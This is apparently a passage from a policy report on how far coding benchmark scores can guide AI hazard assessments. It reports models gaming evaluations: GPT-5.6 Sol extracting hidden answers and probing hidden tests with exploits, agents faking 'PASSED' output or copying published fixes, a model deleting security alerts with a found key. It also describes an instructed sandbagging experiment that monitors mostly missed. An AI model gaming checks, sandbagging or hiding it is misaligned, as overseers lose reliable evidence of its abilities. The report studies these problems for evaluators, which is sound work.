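Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0% on the same benchmark, failing only 25 problems. It therefore passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones, which OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A good programmer who knows a project's habits might guess some of the unstated requirements, but contamination is another likely explanation.

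OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework, had probably added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. This proves that the models had memorized some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

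Contamination makes a score overstate what a model can do with unfamiliar software. A model that has memorized a fix to Django may not be able to analyze a bank's private payment system. Contamination should distort comparisons between models of similar age less, since their training data probably included much the same public code. Memorization also has some use in attacks on machines with known, unpatched flaws.

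One remedy is to write new problems and keep most of them private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 newly written tasks, 76 of them private, and checks them for similarity to 93 public datasets.

### Faults in both directions

After its audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken. Neither group examined the 445 tasks the filter let through, so the estimate may be too low.

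Many of these faults cause correct answers to fail, as in Verified, but some let wrong answers pass. The engineers found tests that covered too little of the requested change in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found them in only 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to repair the benchmark by removing 89 tasks and changing 391 others, which left 642. In one removed task, the agent had to add a cache, which stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed. Far more often, the tests required something missing from the instructions, which was the main fault in 141 tasks. Whenever the team rewrote instructions to fix a fault like this, an engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve the new version from the text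 alone.

The team changed or removed 66% of the tasks, but this doesn't mean that all of them had been giving wrong results. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, and some of these changes just stopped the scoring program from running tests unrelated to the task.

Benchmark errors in opposite directions can hide differences between models. A model that writes working code in an unexpected style loses points on overly strict tests, while one that writes plausible but incomplete code gains points on weak tests. The two could get the same score, but the first is much more useful to someone building an exploit because an incomplete exploit doesn't work.

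### Scores near the maximum

On the repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 99.1%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.5%. These scores are so close to 100% that the test can hardly measure further improvement in the best models.

The formula behind Epoch AI's index shows why. In that formula, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed factor. Suppose a new model has three times the odds of its predecessor on every task. The same gain looks very different depending on where the older model started:

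| Older model's score | Newer model's score | Extra tasks solved out of 642 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | about 160 |
| 90% | 96.4% | about 41 |
| 99% | 99.7% | about 4 |

A difference of four tasks is too small to distinguish from luck. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5 spans about nine tasks, from 98.4% to 99.8%. A government that watched only this benchmark would conclude that progress had stopped, even if the models were improving as fast as before.

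Saturation can also hide differences between weaker models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set (94.9% against 93.2%), but on a subset of 51 hard tasks, Gemini solved 30 and Sonnet solved 45. The models ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. Still, anyone choosing which model to test for dangerous abilities would learn much more from the hard tasks. Opus 5 solved all but one of these, so they will soon be too easy as well.

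### Cheating on the scoring rule

When an agent passes the tests without doing the task, how evaluators treat the result can matter more than anything else about the measurement. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. On its standard harness, METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

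| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated |

At 40 hours a week, the lowest estimate is less than two days of work and the highest is nearly seven weeks. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by METR's usual rule, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview.

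Counting every case of cheating as a failure probably makes the score too low, because a model may cheat on tasks that it could have done honestly. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model copied the published solution from GitHub word for word in 351 of the tasks that it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of them. Scoring all 351 as failures would therefore have been wrong for about two-thirds of the tasks, and scoring them all as passes would have been wrong for the rest. The proportions could be quite different for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks. The best option for evaluators is to block the shortcut and run the task again.

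Blocking every shortcut is hard. Without internet access, some agents altered the copies of software libraries that the scoring program used. Dan and colleagues wrote a simple program that changed none of the source code but replaced Python with a script that printed "PASSED". The original scoring program gave it full marks. The researchers now save only the agent's patch and test it on a fresh copy of the project.

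Scoring a cheating run as zero discards information about how hazardous the model is. Extracting hidden code and building exploits against a test environment are hacking skills, and the runs show that the model will use them without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the Hugging Face attack a month later.

METR still judged the model's risk, using the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI's staff also reviewed METR's report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

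### What the harness allows

A model's score also depends on what its harness lets it access. Dan and colleagues describe how another group repaired SWE-bench Pro by blocking code-hosting sites, hiding the tests and improving 102 tasks. One model then failed 186 tasks it had passed before and passed only 15 it had failed. If the group ran all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by about 23 percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

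A restrictive harness can instead make a benchmark understate ability. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon was less than a third as long with a small token budget as with a larger one. This is a failure of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. In a hazard assessment, understating ability is more dangerous than overstating it, because an attacker isn't bound by the evaluator's budget and can retry whenever a program can check the result.

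Differences between harnesses also make models harder to compare. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests Claude models mostly in Claude Code, OpenAI's models in Codex and most others in mini-SWE-agent, so a gap between two companies' models may partly reflect the harnesses. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* instead runs every model in one harness that offers each company's usual tool format. That is better for ranking models, but to find the most each model can do, an evaluator should also test it in the harness where it performs best.

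### Patches that maintainers would reject

A patch can pass every test and still be unfit for use. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by AI agents and 47 of the original human fixes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already merged all of them.

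METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower than with automatic grading. The gap may also be growing, but the evidence is weak, and the difference in trend is no longer statistically significant when METR counts only the leading models.

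These results don't prove that the models couldn't do acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Newer models might do better. But a developer who read a score of 60% as "solves 60% of real problems" would have overestimated what those agents could do alone.

METR's trials of programmers' productivity are another reason to be cautious about benchmark scores. In early 2025, when leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, METR paid experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

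METR (2026) reports a follow-up that began that August. With AI, ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown of 9%. The follow-up probably underestimates the benefit, because people who relied on AI didn't want to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants chose not to submit some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

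### More code and few more releases

Workplace records cover far more programmers than these trials do, though they are worse at separating cause from coincidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, where a pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review. By April 2026, the average number of merged pull requests per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been before the target.

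He and colleagues attribute less than that to AI. They compared developers' output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected the whole company, and found a 1.46-fold increase. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so the extra pull requests were not just old ones split into pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

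People couldn't review all this code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers undid changes no more often than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from the first line of code to the finished product. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps generally rose in four app stores, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not.

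Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines code from the stage before with human effort such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the output of one stage is

(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where code and effort both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no further amount would raise it beyond that unless people also put in more effort. Amdahl's law puts a similar limit on what faster coding can do for research.

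### Programs that only have to work once

Many of these limits matter less to an attacker. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. An attacker can ignore both faults if the program breaks into the target, and doesn't need to get the code approved or release it to customers. For a single attack, the rate at which maintainers accept a model's code can therefore understate its usefulness, and the rate at which its programs pass tests may be a better measure.

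Other faults that led to rejection would also matter to an attacker. According to The Decoder, many of the rejected patches had basic functional errors and didn't fix the problem. METR also recorded patches that solved the problem but broke other parts of the program. An exploit with that kind of fault might crash the target and alert its owner. Code written for a single attack can be messy, but it may have to be more reliable than an ordinary patch.

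Some attackers also need software that lasts. A group that extorts one company after another has to adapt its programs to each new network and change them when security companies learn to recognise them. An agent left running for months needs a scaffold that it can still repair after dozens of changes. METR didn't study attackers, but code that a maintainer would reject as unreadable could become a problem for such attackers within weeks.

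## What coding results can decide in a risk assessment

In a risk assessment, a coding result can trigger closer testing, rule out a danger, or establish that a model has reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

Coding scores can serve as a trigger for further testing if they identify most of the dangerous models early enough to test them. The scores needn't be precise, because hazard evaluations will follow. Ruling out a danger takes much more evidence. The developer must know that the hazardous task requires programming, that the model's true ability is well below what the task needs, and that nobody can make up the difference with better tools or human help. A coding test can establish that a model has reached a threshold only if it measures the ability that the threshold describes.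 If the threshold concerns attacks on power stations, the developer also needs evidence about everything else that such an attack requires.

### A coding trigger for 20 models

Suppose a government agency has to assess 20 new models and can afford full hazard evaluations for about half of them. Five of the models are above a hazard threshold, but the agency doesn't know which. It decides to evaluate every model whose coding score is above a certain level. All the numbers are invented.

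| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the hazard threshold | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Below the hazard threshold | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The trigger catches 80% of the dangerous models and halves the number of evaluations. But 60% of its alarms are false, and it misses one dangerous model.

The same numbers show why the agency shouldn't use the coding score for anything else. Before seeing the scores, the agency would give each model a 25% chance of being dangerous. For a flagged model the chance rises to 40%, so the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. For an unflagged model it falls to 10%, which is far too high to rule out a severe danger.

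If the agency lowered the required score until it flagged 15 models, it might catch all five dangerous ones, but it would have to run five more evaluations. False alarms also become more common when fewer models are dangerous. If only 5 models in 100 were dangerous and the trigger still flagged 80% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones, it would flag 42 models, 38 of them harmless.

Nobody can fill in this table with real models yet. By September 2026, OpenAI had placed only one model at its highest level for cybersecurity, so a trigger's catch rate could only be 0% or 100%. The best models also score so close to the maximum on the repaired SWE-bench Pro that a fixed pass mark would flag all of them. An agency could look for a large gain over the previous model instead, but the result would depend on which benchmark it used.

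### Frameworks and official guidance since 2025

OpenAI replaced its 2023 *Preparedness Framework* with a second version in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together but expresses concern about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

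The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares six companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. All six belong to the forum, an industry body, so its advice isn't independent. None of the thresholds is a coding score. Anthropic's threshold concerns the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Google DeepMind's is about whether a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. One of Meta's covers widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which may require very little programming.

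The forum recommends that developers combine several cyber evaluations with other evidence, because one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has reached a threshold. It suggests checking whether the model is much better than existing resources at specific difficult steps, such as finding an unknown flaw, writing complex malware or gaining wider access inside a system. The forum lists capture-the-flag exercises as the published cyber test for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and both those exercises and cyber ranges for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

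Yet the forum's list of offensive cyber benchmarks includes SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to repair ordinary bugs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have cited it in their model reports. Repairing code is relevant to several steps of an attack, but calling SWE-bench Verified a cyber benchmark could make an assessor think a company has tested attacks when it has tested only maintenance. The forum also proposes something more like a trigger, in which a developer would use the amount of training compute to decide which models to consider, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether its relevant general abilities have changed materially. A coding test could be part of that comparison.

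Anthropic's October 2024 checkpoint for programming tasks was close to a trigger based on coding results, but by April 2026 the company was looking at broader evidence on AI research, including the overall rate of progress.

Legal requirements now affect these assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law on transparency. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, and a coding trigger would be a poor way to find models that are good at manipulating people. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework to define and manage the most serious risks.

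OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, now that models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the existing text dates from 2023.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show which kinds of test contributed to which decisions.

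| Decision | General coding or research engineering tests | Tests of the hazardous ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | None | Hacking contests, flaws in web applications, simulated networks | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, AI self-improvement | Changes to internal code, diagnosis of research problems | The same tests | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber, 7 August | Results on coding by agents | Early cyber results, expert assessments | Critical not ruled out |
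| GPT-6 Astra, cyber, 1 September | None | Exploit benchmarks, expert-led and outside tests | Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology and chemistry | None | Laboratory troubleshooting, biological design | High |
| GPT-6 Astra, AI self-improvement | Debugging research code, training small models | The same tests | Below High |

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI defines its High threshold as the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. Programming is a large part of that job, so a research engineering test directly measures much of what the threshold describes.

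Biology tests can involve a lot of programming without being coding benchmarks. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, asked agents to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, however, Astra scored 65.9% and Sol 66.5%. A coding trigger might have given some warning of the gain in reproducing models, but there was no gain on the pathogen questions.

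### GPT-5.3-Codex and the precautionary "High"

A model can be OpenAI's best at programming without getting a High cyber rating. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, though it expected models to cross the threshold soon. Its next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was its most advanced at the time for real software engineering, but OpenAI rated it below High too.

A model at the High level removes bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. OpenAI reviewed past incidents and concluded that severe attacks had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It measured exploitation with capture-the-flag contests, whole attacks with a set of simulated networks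 called Cyber Range, and consistency with CVE-Bench.

OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. If that is correct, a model that fails any of them is below High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it could no longer rule this out.

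The results changed less than the rating did. GPT-5.3-Codex was no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag contests. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, where GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that is about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The clearest gain was on Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex did so in 8.

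Such scores are hard to interpret. In one scenario, the model set off too many security alerts to finish the attack. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model failed. The published result is a failure, even though finding and using the key is a skill that a real attacker would want.

In tests by Irregular, the outside security firm, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at attacking networks (86% against 68%) but not at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%). It solved none of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench. These results wouldn't have established that the model was High, but they were too strong to rule that out.

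Fortune (2026) linked the rating to the model's skill at coding and reasoning. That skill plausibly explains the model's hacking ability, but OpenAI based the rating on cyber tests, and someone with only the model's coding scores couldn't have reached the same rating.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" designation

Coding results played a more direct part in the Astra case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that internal tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding by agents and in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and continued testing.

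OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but its reported gains on the public coding benchmarks DeepSWE and FrontierCode were small. An agency that watched for large gains on those two benchmarks could have missed the one model that OpenAI later designated Critical.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and exploit them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached this level.

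Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI didn't rely on that score alone because some of the flaws were old enough that the model could have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different known flaw and exploited that. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two unreported flaws.

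The strongest evidence came from experiments in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal but couldn't suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. They could supervise it for safety and check its results. Astra had the source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

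The external results were strong but less conclusive. Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges using real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may have used "hardened" differently. The threshold also requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI describes expert-led successes against only a browser and an operating system. Deciding that Astra was Critical therefore involved some judgement about how far these results generalise. The decision was still much better supported than one based on coding scores would have been, because Astra had done the kind of work the threshold describes.

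### How a low score can mislead

In February, OpenAI used two tests to decide that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High for AI self-improvement. In Monorepo-Bench, the model had to make changes to a large internal codebase. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, it had to diagnose 20 research and engineering problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on either test.

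OpenAI later found that some of the 20 problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so part of the evidence for the low rating was weaker than it had seemed. This doesn't mean the rating was wrong, since GPT-5.3-Codex was far from automating AI research by any measure described here. But similar faults could lead to a model closer to the threshold being rated too low.

For Astra, OpenAI used a broader set of tests, including 41 real bugs from its own research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which was below the level OpenAI treats as indicating High. It also trained small models more efficiently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI notes that this doesn't show that Astra can design and run training at the scale of OpenAI's leading models, so even a very high score on the training test wouldn't show on its own that a model had reached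 the threshold.

To rule out a danger, an evaluator needs to know the most that a model can do, but OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound. Refusals can lower scores further. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the experts' 80%, but it scored 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution against ruling out a danger too soon, though it may greatly overstate what the model knows.

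A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on 50 tasks from Monorepo-Bench and to hide it. A monitor that looked for signs of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning caught none. Part of OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system, which had the full record of the model's work, flagged only 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

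Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result isn't evidence that it sandbagged in its real assessments. But the result weakens any safety argument that depends on a low coding score. It is also a problem for using coding scores to trigger follow-up tests, because a model that hid its programming skill would avoid those tests. An evaluator can reduce this risk by also testing some unflagged models.

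### Would a coding trigger burden useful work?

One objection to a coding trigger is that it would penalise a mainly beneficial skill, since most people use programming models for ordinary work. In the invented example, six of the ten flagged models are harmless, and their makers might reasonably object to extra scrutiny brought on by better programming.

Safeguards for dangerous models already inconvenience ordinary users. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI began sending suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicts that this will affect only a very small share of requests. Astra's safeguards reach further. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review the flagged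 action and continue, but if a company uses the model through its own software, the task stops.

These burdens came from the cyber ratings, and a trigger for testing needn't impose any of them. If the agency in the example responds to a flag only by running hazard evaluations, it can clear the six harmless models among the ten flagged without restricting their use. If it restricted all ten without testing, it would burden the users of those six and still miss one dangerous model. The objection is therefore a strong argument against using coding scores to restrict models, but a weak one against using them to decide what to test.

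OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence, and it paused some work on Astra in August before it had finished testing. Such restrictions can be justified when the possible harm is severe, but a harmless model may be restricted because a test was inconclusive. A rule triggered by coding results should therefore set a deadline for follow-up tests and specify what happens if those are inconclusive.

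A trigger would also save less testing work at a company like OpenAI, which already runs automated cyber tests on its leading models. It would be more useful there for deciding which models need expert-led tests, or which unfinished versions to examine during training. It could save more work for an agency that has to choose which of many downloadable models to test when their developers publish few hazard evaluations.

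The extra tests are themselves risky, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a cyber evaluation. An agency that tests all ten flagged models has to contain each one as if it were dangerous, because it won't know which four are until it has the results.
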